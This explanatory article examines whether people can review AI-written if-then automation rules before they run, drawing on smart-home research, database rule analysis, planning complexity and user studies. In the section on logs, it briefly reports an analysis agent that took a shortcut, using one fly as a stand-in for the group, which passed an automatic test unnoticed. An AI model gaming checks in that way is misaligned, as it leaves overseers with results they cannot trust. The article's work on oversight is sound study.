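# Can people audit AI plans written as simple if-then rules before they run?

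## What is a rule program, and what would it mean to audit an AI plan written as one?

A trigger-action rule is an instruction of the form IF something happens, WHILE a condition holds, THEN do something, where the WHILE part is optional. A person who has never programmed can read a rule such as "IF the front door opens WHILE nobody is home THEN send me a message." Households use these rules to run lights, heating and locks. Offices use them to pass data between online services, for example to enter each new order in a spreadsheet. A rule program is a set of rules that run together on the same devices, accounts or services.

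AI models now write these programs on request. A person describes what they want, the model returns a few rules, and the person reviews them before switching them on. This looks attractive to anyone uneasy about handing tasks to an AI system, because the plan is short and readable and hasn't run yet. How much the review helps depends on whether people read the rules correctly, whether they can spot a fault in the program even when they understand every rule, and whether the AI system can act outside the rules they approved. If it can, even a perfect reading tells them little about what it will do.

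### Triggers, conditions and actions

The best-known service of this kind is IFTTT, short for "if this, then that". When it launched in 2010, each program had one trigger and one action. According to IFTTT's *What is an Applet*, its current programs, called Applets, can have several actions and a filter that works as a condition, and they run more than a billion times a month. Zapier offers much the same for office software, and Samsung's SmartThings and the open-source Home Assistant do it for devices in the home. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), a paper on smart-home reminders, lists IFTTT, Zapier and Home Assistant among the platforms that made trigger-action rules popular. It also describes the main limit of such rules, that single pairs of trigger and action cope badly with behaviour that depends on context.

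The platforms label the parts differently. Samsung's *Use automations in SmartThings* has the user fill two boxes, "If" and "Then", and calls whatever goes in the "If" box a "condition". Home Assistant has three headings: "When", "And if" and "Then do". The extra heading separates triggers from conditions, a distinction that often affects what a rule means. A trigger is an event that happens at one moment, such as a door opening, while a condition is a state that lasts for a time, such as a door being open.

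Home Assistant's *Understanding automations* illustrates this with a rule for a man called Paulus that amounts to: IF Paulus enters home WHILE it is after sunset THEN turn on the living room lights. Suppose he gets home at five and the sun sets at six. The lights stay off at six, because only his arrival starts the rule, and the sun was still up when he arrived. Someone who took "and it is after sunset" in its everyday sense could easily expect them to come on then. The software checks the condition only once, as Home Assistant's *Automation conditions* explains, so the actions also continue if the condition stops being true just afterwards.

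Much of the confidence that ordinary people can handle such rules comes from *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home* by Ur, McManus and colleagues (2014). They examined 67,169 programs shared on IFTTT and found that users had paired triggers and actions in a great many different ways. In their usability test with 226 participants, inexperienced users quickly learned to create programs with several triggers or several actions. This is good evidence that people can write rules, but a reviewer has to take a finished program from elsewhere and work out where it departs from what the user wanted. Even writing rules may not stay easy, as Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, describe visual rule editors as intuitive for simple tasks but increasingly taxing as the automation grows.

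### From a wish to a running program

The proposal to have an AI model write the rules has four steps. A person states a wish in ordinary language. A model turns the wish into rules. In pre-execution review, the person reads the rules and approves, edits or rejects them before anything runs. Software then runs the approved rules whenever their triggers occur, without further approval.

Yu and colleagues built a research prototype, IoTGPT, that works this way on SmartThings. A language model first classifies the request as a standing rule, a command to carry out at once, or a question about the home. IoTGPT then fetches the list of connected devices, so that the model is less likely to include devices the house does not have. The model breaks the request into subtasks, writes the device commands for each one with blanks for values such as the temperature, and fills the blanks using evidence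 of the user's preferences. Where there is no such evidence, it picks a cautious default and flags the choice. The user then sees the proposal for the first time and can add a subtask or change a value. SmartThings installs the finished rules and runs them when their triggers and conditions are met.

Yu and colleagues deliberately put a single review at the end to spare users from supervising each step. In their study with 15 participants, IoTGPT required less mental effort and was easier to use than existing approaches. These results count in the product's favour but are weak evidence about oversight, because a review can feel easy either when the proposal is clear or when the reviewer barely looks at it.

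Two current products work in a similar way. One is "Help me create", a feature in the Google Home app that takes a request such as "Lock all the doors when everyone's away" or the much vaguer "Help me sleep better". Gemini, Google's AI model, drafts the triggers (which the app calls starters), the conditions and the actions. The person sees a short overview, can open and edit every part, and must save the automation before it can become active. The app blocks an automation with errors, such as one that needs a device the home lacks or sets a value the device does not support, until someone fixes it. These checks establish that the automation can run, but the person has to judge whether it does what they meant. Google advises users to review each behaviour before saving changes, to avoid errors and conflicts. The reviewer also needs to check how the parts combine, because any one of several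 starters can set off the automation, while several conditions can mean "all of these" or "any of these". One administrator's approval can affect everyone who lives in the home.

Zapier's assistant, Copilot, drafts a trigger and a series of actions across business software. Zapier's *Use the power of AI to generate Zap workflows* describes two modes. In "Ask as you build", Copilot waits for the user to confirm each suggestion. In "Auto-build", the default, it sets up as much as it can and summarises its work in a sidebar, where the user can click to see its reasoning. In both modes, the user presses Publish to turn the program on. A program may have up to 100 steps, too many for most people to read quickly. Copilot also chooses which of the user's connected accounts each step will use, starting with any that matches the user's Zapier e-mail address. A reviewer who reads only the triggers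 and actions could therefore approve a sensible program that runs on the wrong account.

IFTTT has gone furthest in advertising speed. In *From idea to automation in 1 minute* (2026), the company timed five programs from typed sentence to working Applet, and none took longer than 72 seconds. In one of them, a note listing the contents of the fridge triggers a request to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to invent a recipe and e-mail it. This is an open-ended step, meaning that an AI model decides its content while the program runs. The person who approves it knows that an e-mail will come but cannot know what will be in it. That hardly matters for a recipe, but it would matter more if the step were "reply suitably" to a customer's complaint.

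An AI system may also be able to act without using rules. IFTTT lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT build Applets from a plain-language description, but the same connection also lets them turn off the lights or change the thermostat directly. Approving an Applet therefore does not by itself confine the assistant to it. An approved program is a binding plan only if the surrounding software prevents the system from acting outside it.

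### Seven rules to approve

Suppose a householder asks an AI model to "keep the house cool and let couriers in". The model answers with this program:

- **R1** IF temperature rises above 26 °C THEN turn on air conditioning.
- **R2** IF temperature rises above 26 °C THEN open window.
- **R3** IF window opens THEN turn off air conditioning.
- **R4** IF air conditioning turns off THEN close window.
- **R5** IF a delivery message arrives THEN unlock front door.
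- **R6** IF front door unlocks THEN turn off hall camera.
- **R7** IF clock reaches 19:00 THEN lock front door.

Every rule has one trigger and one action, and none has a condition. The program is far shorter than Zapier's limit and takes less than a minute to read. It has faults, and readers who want to test whether they can spot them can decide whether to approve, edit or reject the program, and write down their reasons, before reading on.

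### Other points at which a person could check

The householder could have checked the model in other ways. The model might have given a plan in prose, such as "I'll use the air conditioning and the windows to keep things comfortable, and make sure deliveries can get in." It might have requested permission by phone each time it was about to switch something on or unlock something. Or it might have simply done the job and left a log to read in the evening.

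*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, divides human supervision of AI agents by when it happens. AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools or devices. Before a run, a person can steer the agent by setting limits and revising its plan. During the run, the person can monitor the agent and approve or stop its actions, and afterwards they can audit the record. The primer draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary analysis tasks.

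A prose plan and a rule program are both written before the run. The prose plan is easier to read, but it leaves the agent to decide what "comfortable" means, when to open the windows and what counts as a delivery. Passi and Singh stress that agents revise their plans as they meet errors and fill gaps, so the user's goal, the plan and the actions can stop matching. R1 is less flexible because it contains a number that the software applies as written, even on a hot day.

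A person who approves each action can check the facts when the action comes up. If the agent asks "Unlock the front door?", they can look out and see whether a courier is standing there. But they are constantly interrupted, and as Passi and Singh point out, an agent whose every action needs review loses much of its practical value. A person who approves R5 answers the question once for all future deliveries, including those that arrive when nobody is home to look. This removes the interruptions, but the reviewer has to imagine in advance the cases they are agreeing to.

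Logs, by contrast, record what did happen, so the reader doesn't have to imagine it. But they can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer this one trivia question. Still, logs can reveal faults that a test misses. In another case from the biology laboratory, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies and used one fly as a stand-in for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the result passed the automatic test, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they traced how the agent had worked. Finding a fault afterwards may be soon enough for a data analysis, but it is a poor way to learn what a plan does with a front door.

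### What would count as oversight

Passi and Singh name four components of effective oversight. Knowledge means understanding the system's abilities, limits and typical failures. Observation means seeing enough of what the system is doing, including its intermediate steps and assumptions, and being able to interpret it. Control is the power to direct the system, for instance by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions. Timely intervention means stopping or correcting the system before errors compound. Intervention depends on the other three, since being able to pause a system helps little if the person can't tell when to do it. When those conditions are missing, Passi and Singh call the oversight "nominal", meaning that an approval prompt gives the appearance of supervision without the means to act on it. They find this imbalance common, partly because a confirmation prompt is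 easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

Timing is the easiest requirement for a rule program to meet, because review comes before the first run. The reviewer also needs to know how the software works, for example that it checks a condition only once. They need to see the rules already installed as well as the new ones, since all of them will run on the same devices. Control requires both the ability to change or refuse a rule and software that makes the system follow the rules that remain. The householder could see all seven rules above, which would meet part of the need for observation but wouldn't provide any of the required knowledge.

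The four components describe what a reviewer needs, but not how well a given reviewer performs. Passi and Singh argue for them from fieldwork with scientific agents and do not measure how much each contributes. Measuring a reviewer's performance requires testing them on programs whose faults are known beforehand, then counting how many faulty programs the reviewer rejects and how many sound ones the reviewer accepts. A program is faulty here if, in some situation that could really arise, it does something the person who asked for it would not want.

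An invented example shows why both counts matter. Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 programs and 100 are faulty. A reviewer catches 50 of the faulty programs and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound programs | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| All programs | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Review lowers the share of faulty programs that go live from 10% to 5.8%, or 50 of the 860 approved. Half the faulty programs still go live, now with a person's approval. The review also rejects 140 programs, 90 of which had nothing wrong with them.

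The general formula is short. If *p* is the share of programs that are faulty before review, *c* the share of faulty programs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound programs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then the share of faulty programs among the approved ones is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The share of approved programs that are faulty falls below *p* only when the catch rate *c* is larger than the false-alarm rate *f*. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each program would, on average, reject half the faulty programs and half the sound ones, so 10% of the approved programs would still be faulty. A catch rate is therefore almost useless without the false-alarm rate.

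Overall accuracy is misleading in a different way. The reviewer in the table judges 860 of the 1,000 programs correctly, rejecting 50 faulty ones and approving 810 sound ones. Someone who approved every program without reading it would be right about 900, because most of the programs are sound. An experiment that reported only the percentage of correct decisions would therefore rank this person above the reviewer in the table, who caught some of the faulty programs.

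The sum also counts all faults equally, which is a weakness. A program that wastes electricity counts the same as one that exposes a home to burglars, so a reviewer could achieve a respectable catch rate by finding faults of the first kind while missing every fault of the second.

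## How can a few simple rules go wrong together?

Each of the first four rules in the householder's program makes sense on its own. R1 and R2 respond to heat, R3 prevents cooling while the window is open, and R4 shuts the window once the air conditioning has turned off. Problems begin when the room passes 26 °C and all four rules apply.

### What happens at 26 °C

Suppose the temperature rises above 26 °C while the air conditioning is off and the window is closed. R1 and R2 have the same trigger, so the software has to run one of them first. If it finishes everything one rule sets off before turning to the next, and an order to switch off a device that is already off causes no event, the final state of the house depends on which rule runs first.

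| Step | If R1 goes first | If R2 goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 turns on the air conditioning | R2 opens the window |
| 2 | R2 opens the window | R3 orders the air conditioning off, but it is off already, so R4 does not fire |
| 3 | R3 turns off the air conditioning | R1 turns on the air conditioning |
| 4 | R4 closes the window | |
| Result | Window closed, air conditioning off | Window open, air conditioning on |

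If R1 goes first, the room stays hot. R1 and R2 fire only at the moment the temperature rises above 26 °C, so neither will fire again until it has dropped to 26 °C or lower and risen above 26 °C again. If R2 goes first, the air conditioning runs with the window open. R3 should have prevented this waste, but it fired before the air conditioning was on.

The program's text alone doesn't determine which of these will happen, because the result also depends on how the software schedules its work. If it puts newly triggered rules at the back of a queue, R1 and R2 both run before R3, and the room ends up hot and shut whether R1 or R2 runs first. *TAPInspector* (2021), a paper on checking smart-home rules automatically, notes that conflicting actions can put a system into an unknown state, depending on how the platform handles simultaneous actions. *Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (2019)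 describes such a race on SmartThings, in which two automations set one device to opposite values at about the same time. The device's final state is usually unpredictable because it depends on the exact sequence and timing.

### The faults and their names

Two rules conflict when they can fire at about the same time and have opposite effects. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Bob, whose door locks at 7 p.m. under one rule and unlocks when he arrives home under another. If Bob arrives at exactly 7, the door could end up locked or unlocked. If he arrives at 8, the rules don't conflict, but he may believe the first rule will lock the door behind him, when it won't run again until the next evening.

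Two rules can also conflict without sharing a trigger. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) describes a house where, when someone leaves home, one rule locks the front door and another sets the thermostat to "Away". A third rule sets the thermostat to "Manual" whenever the door locks. Each departure therefore sends the thermostat two conflicting commands, one directly and one because the door locked.

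That detour is a chain, in which one rule's action triggers another rule. McCall and colleagues give an example with two rules: IF the user nears home THEN unlock door, and IF the door is unlocked THEN turn off the security camera. R5 and R6 form the same kind of chain, with a courier's message in place of the user's approach. Chains are easiest to see when the same device appears in both rules. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*, point out that rules can also connect through the physical world. If one rule turns on a heater at six and another opens the window when the room gets warm, the first can trigger the second even though the rules share no device.

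A loop is a chain of rules that leads back to one that has already fired. Two rules form a loop if one turns a lamp on whenever it goes off and the other turns it off whenever it comes on. Few people would write that pair on purpose, but a longer loop is easier to build by accident. In an example from Corno and colleagues, one rule saves photos posted on Facebook to the phone's library, a second posts photos added to the library on Instagram, and a third posts photos from Instagram on Facebook.

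A missing reversal occurs when one rule makes a change and no rule undoes it. In Palekar and colleagues' example, someone writes a rule that turns the lights on at six in the evening but forgets the rule to turn them off at midnight. The householder's program has the same fault because R6 turns off the hall camera and none of the seven rules turns it on again. Only actions with a lasting effect can have this fault, which excludes actions with no natural "off", such as adding a row to a spreadsheet.

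Repeated triggering means a rule fires more often than its author expected. Suppose one rule makes a cat feeder release a portion when the cat flap opens, and a second rule does the same when a sensor detects movement in the kitchen. A cat that comes in and walks to its bowl gets two portions, and a cat that goes in and out all afternoon gets many more. *TAPInspector* notes that duplicated actions may be redundant, as with repeated notifications, or harmful, as with repeated transactions.

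Rules can interfere with each other when they treat an action that takes time as if it finished at once. One rule might start the coffee machine at seven, and another might switch it off when the last person leaves the kitchen. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but if everyone leaves while the coffee is still brewing, the second rule will stop the machine before the coffee is ready.

### Rules that stay silent

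Confusing events with states can make a rule wrong even before it interacts with other rules. In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) argued that earlier work on more expressive rules had neglected a key distinction between kinds of trigger. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) still described confusion between events and states as common among non-programmers.

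Palekar and colleagues show that a rule can go wrong when it joins two events with "and". A rule that sends an e-mail "if I arrive at work and it is 9am" works only if the person arrives exactly at nine. Someone who arrives at ten to nine gets no message, though the rule's author probably wanted to record being on time. Joining two states causes a different problem. If a rule applies when "the door is open and the light is on", it is unclear whether it should act once, when both become true, or keep acting for as long as both stay true.

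A rule can distinguish correctly between events and states and still lack some of the triggers it needs. In *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, Nandi and Ernst examined 96 rules written by users of openHAB, an open-source home automation platform, and found that 77 had too few event triggers. One rule was meant to keep Christmas lamps on whenever the household was at home and awake. It fired only when the house's "sleeping" setting changed from on to off, so the lamps would stay off when a family returned from an evening out.

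In another of Nandi and Ernst's examples, two rules together cause a worse problem. The first is meant to keep the house from being marked "away" and "sleeping" at once, but it checks only when "away" changes. If "sleeping" comes on later, both settings stay on. The second rule silences visitor alerts while "sleeping" is on, so the owner of an empty house isn't alerted when someone is at the door. They inferred the missing triggers from what each rule does when it fires, and confirmed them by inspecting the rules. This method assumes that a rule's action correctly reflects what its owner wanted, so the figure of 77 would include any rule that an owner deliberately set to fire less often.

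### How the published lists differ

Several groups of researchers have classified these faults. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), by Brackenbury and colleagues, identifies ten classes involving control flow, timing and inaccurate user expectations. McCall and colleagues collected twelve anti-patterns from earlier research, including two about privacy and trust. Palekar and colleagues list nine classes of error, and Corno and colleagues list three. The longer lists mostly split the same faults into narrower classes, and the names vary.

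| Fault | McCall and colleagues | Palekar and colleagues | Corno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Opposite Behaviors | Feature interaction | Inconsistency |
| Chain | Chain | Feature chaining | No separate class |
| Loop | Loops | No separate class | Loop |
| Missing reversal | Un-Paired Rules | Lack of action reversal | No separate class |
| Duplicated action | Same Behaviors | No separate class | Redundancy |
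| Action that takes time | Extended Behavior | No separate class | No separate class |
| Event-state confusion | No separate class | Event+event and state+state rules | No separate class |

A pattern listed in a catalogue of errors is a reason to look more closely, but it may be exactly what someone wants. For example, a chain of rules that turns on the hall light when the door unlocks is useful. Palekar and colleagues therefore sort the errors by what software could do about them. Software can use logic alone to reject a rule that joins two events with "and". It can detect a conflict or a missing reversal, but only the user knows whether either was intended. It may be unable to detect a forgotten action. A rule that locks the front and back doors at nine is well formed, and nothing in it shows that its author also meant to lock the basement door.

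### A repair that makes a loop

Suppose the householder tries the program on a warm afternoon, finds the room hot and the window shut, and adds a rule for that very situation:

- **R8** IF window closes WHILE temperature is above 26 °C THEN turn on air conditioning and open window.

When R4 next closes the window, R8 turns on the air conditioning and opens the window. Opening the window triggers R3, which turns the air conditioning off. That triggers R4, which closes the window, and closing the window triggers R8 again. The window keeps opening and closing, and the air conditioning keeps starting and stopping, for as long as the room stays above 26 °C.

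The order of the two actions in R8 also matters. Suppose the software opens the window first and, as before, handles all the consequences before taking the next action. The air conditioning is already off when R3 runs, R4 does not trigger, and R8 then turns the air conditioning on. This avoids the loop but leaves the air conditioning running with the window open. A reviewer would have to notice the difference between "turn on air conditioning and open window" and "open window and turn on air conditioning", which mean the same thing in everyday English.

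Database researchers encountered this problem well before smart homes existed. An active database contains rules that automatically change some data when other data change. In *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, Lee and Ling (1999) imagine one rule that raises an employee's salary whenever their allowance goes up, and another that raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary goes up. A single pay rise in accounts would trigger endless increases in both salary and allowance.

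A triggering graph shows such arrangements. It has a point for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another wherever the first rule's action can set off the second. For the original seven rules, the arrows are R2 → R3 → R4 and R5 → R6, while R1 and R7 have none. Lee and Ling explain that rules whose graph contains no cycle always stop. A chain can move only along the arrows, so it must run out of rules if no path returns to an earlier one. R8 adds the arrows R4 → R8 and R8 → R3, which complete the cycle R3 → R4 → R8 → R3.

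Rules can form a cycle in the graph without running forever. Their conditions may exclude each other. If one rule applies only to values above 1 and the other only to values below 1, neither can pass the same value to the other. Other cycles repeat a few times and stop. In one of Lee and Ling's examples, a rule adds a row to a table and so triggers itself, but the contents of the new rows guarantee that its condition soon fails. Debray and Hickey note in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that many natural tasks have this form, with rules repeating until the data meet some condition.

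The loop through R8 can also end, because R8 does nothing once the temperature is 26 °C or lower. But R3 stops the air conditioning almost as soon as it starts, so when the loop ends depends mainly on the weather. Even with a proof that the loop must end some time that evening, the repeated cycling could still wear out the window motor.

The guarantee for graphs without cycles can fail if someone has left out an arrow. Turning off the air conditioning lets a cool room warm up, so R3 can trigger R2 through the temperature. With that arrow added, the original program contains the cycle R2 → R3 → R2, though it is slow because the room has to cool and warm up again each round. *TAPInspector* separates immediate physical effects from slow ones, and criticises earlier methods for raising false alarms by ignoring the difference.

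### The same result in any order

In 1994, Baralis and Widom's *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* described two properties that rule writers want to be sure of. Termination means that rule processing always stops eventually, whatever the starting data and whatever change triggers the rules. Confluence means that the final state is the same regardless of the order in which the triggered rules run. The paper built on methods that Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein had developed for Starburst, a research database system. Aiken and colleagues wrote that without such methods, rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer" (quoted in *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules*).

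Two of Baralis and Widom's bank rules show that rules with conflicting actions can still be confluent, meaning that they produce the same result in either order. One sets the interest rate to zero on any account with a balance below 500. The other raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both apply to an account with a balance of 400 and a rate of 1.5%. If the first rule runs before the second, the rate falls to zero and the second no longer applies. If the second runs before the first, the rate rises to 2% and the first rule then cuts it to zero.

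R1 to R4 fail this test, as the two traces at 26 °C show. If we count only the direct arrows, the rules always stop, but they can stop in different states. With R8 added, they may not stop for hours. Deleting R2 would have been a better repair than adding R8. The heat would then trigger only R1, the air conditioning would come on, and the window would stay shut. The program would still lack a rule to turn the air conditioning off once the room was cool.

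Termination and confluence are attractive automatic checks because a machine can test for them without information about what the householder wants. For the same reason, they miss many problems. For example, R5 and R6 pass both checks because they stop after two steps and always end in the same state, but that state leaves the front door unlocked and the hall camera off.

### Why a short program can be hard to review

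Reading time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules in a program, but the number of possible interactions between rules grows faster. A program of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so seven rules make 21 pairs and thirty make 435. At ten seconds a pair, a reviewer would need three and a half minutes to check the first program and more than an hour to check the second.

Checking the rules in pairs isn't enough either. No two rules in the loop through R8 trigger each other, so a reviewer who checked all 28 pairs among the eight rules would find several chains but no loop. Checking groups of three would mean reviewing 56 groups for eight rules and 4,060 for thirty.

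These counts overstate the work in one respect, because most pairs of rules have little to do with each other. Among the original seven rules, three pairs are linked directly in a chain (R2 with R3, R3 with R4, R5 with R6), three give opposite orders to the same device (R1 with R3, R2 with R4, R5 with R7), and one shares a trigger (R1 with R2). The other 14 pairs have no such link. A reader could group the rules by device and ignore most of the other pairs, but would miss physical connections such as the one between the air conditioning and the temperature.

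The number of situations in which a program may run is harder to reduce. Twenty devices that can each be on or off have 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, joint states, and each additional device doubles that number. The state matters because it can change a rule's effect. R3 started a chain in one trace above but did nothing in the other.

A small set of rules may also need many steps to reach its worst state. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system with six on-off facts and 13 possible actions. Each action requires one fact to be on or off and changes one other fact. Starting with everything off, one of the 64 possible combinations takes at least 30 steps to reach. The system is a mathematical construction and is unlikely to appear in a home, but a person trying out a program like this for a few minutes could easily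 conclude that the combination never occurs.

### How hard is it to rule out a bad state?

A reviewer often wants to know whether a program can ever lead to a bad state, such as an unlocked door with nobody at home. Research on automated planning deals with nearly the same question. A planner starts with an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards. STRIPS is one of the earliest formal languages for such problems.

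If every rule has its own button, each rule reads "IF someone presses this button WHILE these conditions hold THEN do this", and people may press the buttons in any order. Asking whether some sequence of presses leads to the bad state is then the same as asking whether a plan exists with the bad state as its goal.

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A computer can always find the answer using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory limit. In the worst cases, the time taken by every known method grows exponentially. The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Jonsson and colleagues showed in 2014 that it still holds with at most two preconditions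 and one effect, as Edelkamp and colleagues recount.

The button version with one precondition and one effect matches the basic trigger-action rule, which has one WHILE and one THEN. Bylander's results show that this case is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has a fast general method. Edelkamp and colleagues reported in February 2026 that its exact difficulty was still unknown. Bylander also found that planning becomes easy when actions have no preconditions. Many rules without a WHILE part still fall outside that easy case because their trigger contains a hidden precondition. For example, the air conditioning can turn off only if it was on.

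Bylander's argument that the check needs only modest memory also shows why it can be slow. Suppose we want to know whether a twenty-device house can get from state A to state B. If it can, it can do so in fewer than 1,048,576 steps, the number of possible states, because a longer route would repeat a state and could be shortened by cutting out the loop. The computer picks a halfway state and checks whether A leads to it and whether it leads to B, each in half the steps. It splits each of these checks the same way. After about 20 halvings, only single steps are left to check, and the computer has to store only about one state per level. But it may have to try every possible halfway state at every level, which can take a very long time.

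*Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (2016) gives the same upper limit for policies that repeatedly choose actions based on the current state. Deciding whether such a system can reach a given state takes at most a moderate amount of memory.

These results describe the worst case for methods that must work on every program, so they don't show that the rules in an ordinary house are hard to check. The seven-rule program has just 32 joint states, made up of four devices with two settings each and a temperature that is either above 26 °C or not. Even with twenty devices, a computer with enough memory can list the reachable states directly instead of using the halving trick. It starts from the present state, tries every event and every order of rules, and records each new state along with any rules still waiting to run. If the number of waiting rules has a fixed maximum, the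 search must eventually run out of new states. By then the search will have found a route to every bad state that can occur, so any bad state missing from the list is impossible, as long as the description of the house is right.

Programs of this kind are also simple enough that a computer can shrink the problem before checking it. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) describes a checker that groups values with the same effects and removes devices and rules that are irrelevant to the question. A thermometer may report hundreds of different temperatures, but for R1 and R2 the checker needs only two groups, temperatures above 26 °C and all others. For a question about the front door, it can remove R1 to R4.

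There is no such assurance for general computer code, because its memory may keep growing and it may never return to an earlier state. No method can decide for every such program whether it will stop. Lee and Ling note that this is true even of database triggers, and their salary example suggests why. Each round produces a larger number, so a search through the states would never finish. Bylander cites a similar boundary in planning, where the question becomes undecidable only when there are infinitely many possible objects.

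Some products that people now use to automate their work fall on the harder side of this boundary. A program that adds a row to a spreadsheet for each new order, and later acts on the spreadsheet's contents, has a memory that grows with every order. A checker can still handle it by limiting the number of rows, but then its answer covers only spreadsheets up to that size. Open-ended steps are difficult for a different reason. If a rule has an AI model "reply suitably", a cautious checker has to allow for any reply the model can send, including one that sets off another rule.

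## Can people predict what a set of rules will do?

A computer can check a rule program by tracing it through every state it can reach. A person reviewing the same program has to do some of this tracing in their head, at least for the situations that matter most to them. Several groups of researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them finished rules, describing a situation and asking what will happen. A reviewer must also judge whether the result is what they wanted, but someone who wrongly expects the front door to be locked at eight has no reason to object to the rules.

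Huang and Cakmak drew attention to the difference between events and states, and sorted actions by how long they last. An instantaneous action, such as sending a message, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing coffee, takes a while and then finishes by itself. A sustained action, such as turning on a light, leaves something in a new state. In two user studies, they found that people interpreted trigger-action programs inconsistently and made errors when writing them to produce a given behaviour.

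Readers could disagree about the rule "IF it is raining THEN turn on the porch light", which joins a state to a sustained action. It could mean that the light comes on when the rain starts and stays on even after the rain stops, or that it goes off when the rain stops. If two people read the rule differently, at least one of them is wrong about what the software will do.

### Four features and a front door

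Even a single device can be hard to predict if several features control it. In 2017 Svetlana Yarosh of the University of Minnesota and Pamela Zave of AT&T's research laboratory asked people about an electronic door lock with four automatic features. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, had already described such a lock:

- **Electronic Operation** locks or unlocks the door when someone requests it at a panel by the door, and holds that setting for one minute.
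- **Hands-Free Entry** unlocks the door when a resident's car arrives, and holds it unlocked for three minutes.
- **Intruder Defense** locks the door when sensors behind the house detect a possible intruder, and holds it locked until the all-clear.
- **Night Lock** holds the door locked all night.

When two features conflict, the lock follows the one with the higher priority. Electronic Operation has the highest priority and Night Lock the lowest. A feature controls the lock only while its situation lasts, and when no feature controls it, the lock stays as it is.

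Yarosh's *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* describes one of the questions: You drive home with a car full of shopping, and five minutes later you are still carrying it in. Is the door locked or unlocked?

Hands-Free Entry unlocked the door when you arrived and stopped controlling it three minutes later. In the daytime no other feature takes over, so the door is still unlocked. At night, Night Lock would take over at that point and lock the door while you were still going back and forth.

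People guessing between two answers would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 87% suggests that most of them shared the same wrong expectation. Yarosh thinks that people expect an automated lock to err on the side of keeping the door locked, even where an ordinary lock would stay as they had left it. The top scorer, a lawyer, still got at least one question wrong.

*A Room With an Overview* (2024), a paper on making household devices more transparent, reports that the study had 20 participants and 20 scenarios, and that the participants claimed to understand how the features interacted. The 87% can't be a share of 20 people, since 17 would be 85% and 18 would be 90%, so the exact count is unclear. Yarosh also picked a question that most people got wrong, so the result is a poor estimate of their average accuracy.

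Still, the result casts some doubt on the claim by Zave and colleagues, who designed the lock, that people could understand the interactions. They reported in 2015 that a user study supported this claim, but everyone who took the test two years later got at least one answer wrong. The designers had chosen to leave the lock unchanged when no feature is in control so that residents wouldn't have to decide in advance how long it takes to unload a car.

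### Sound rules and faulty rules

The lock worked as its designers intended, so the errors came from readers who expected something else. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues studied rules that were themselves faulty. They assigned each of 153 online participants to one of several ways of expressing time in rules, then tested whether they could predict what a series of rules would do. Half of the rules had a fault from one of ten classes the researchers had identified. For most of those classes, participants found the rules harder to predict when the fault was present.

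This is a problem for reviewers, who most need to predict a program correctly when it is faulty. One likely reason is that people can often predict a sound program without following its rules, by working out what it is meant to do and assuming that it does it. That assumption is wrong only when the program is faulty.

A smaller experiment shows how large the gap can be. In *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022) tested 30 students at the University of Trento who had never programmed. Each student read six scenarios, each with a goal, one or two rules meant to achieve it, and a four-option question about what would happen. In one scenario, the goal was for the windows to close if it rained and reopen afterwards if somebody was home. The question was what would happen to open windows when rain began. A student could have chosen the correct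 answer, that they would close, after reading only the goal.

In four of the scenarios the rules achieved the goal. In the other two they did not, because one set of rules formed a loop and the other triggered repeatedly. Each student saw half of the scenarios with every trigger introduced by IF, and half with WHEN for events and WHILE for states. Each half included one faulty set. The students answered 79% of the questions correctly with WHEN and WHILE, and 64% with IF. Zancanaro and colleagues also counted the correct answers on the faulty sets, and subtracting these from the totals gives the results for the sound ones:

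| | WHEN and WHILE | IF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on sound rules | 54 of 60 (90%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Correct on faulty rules | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

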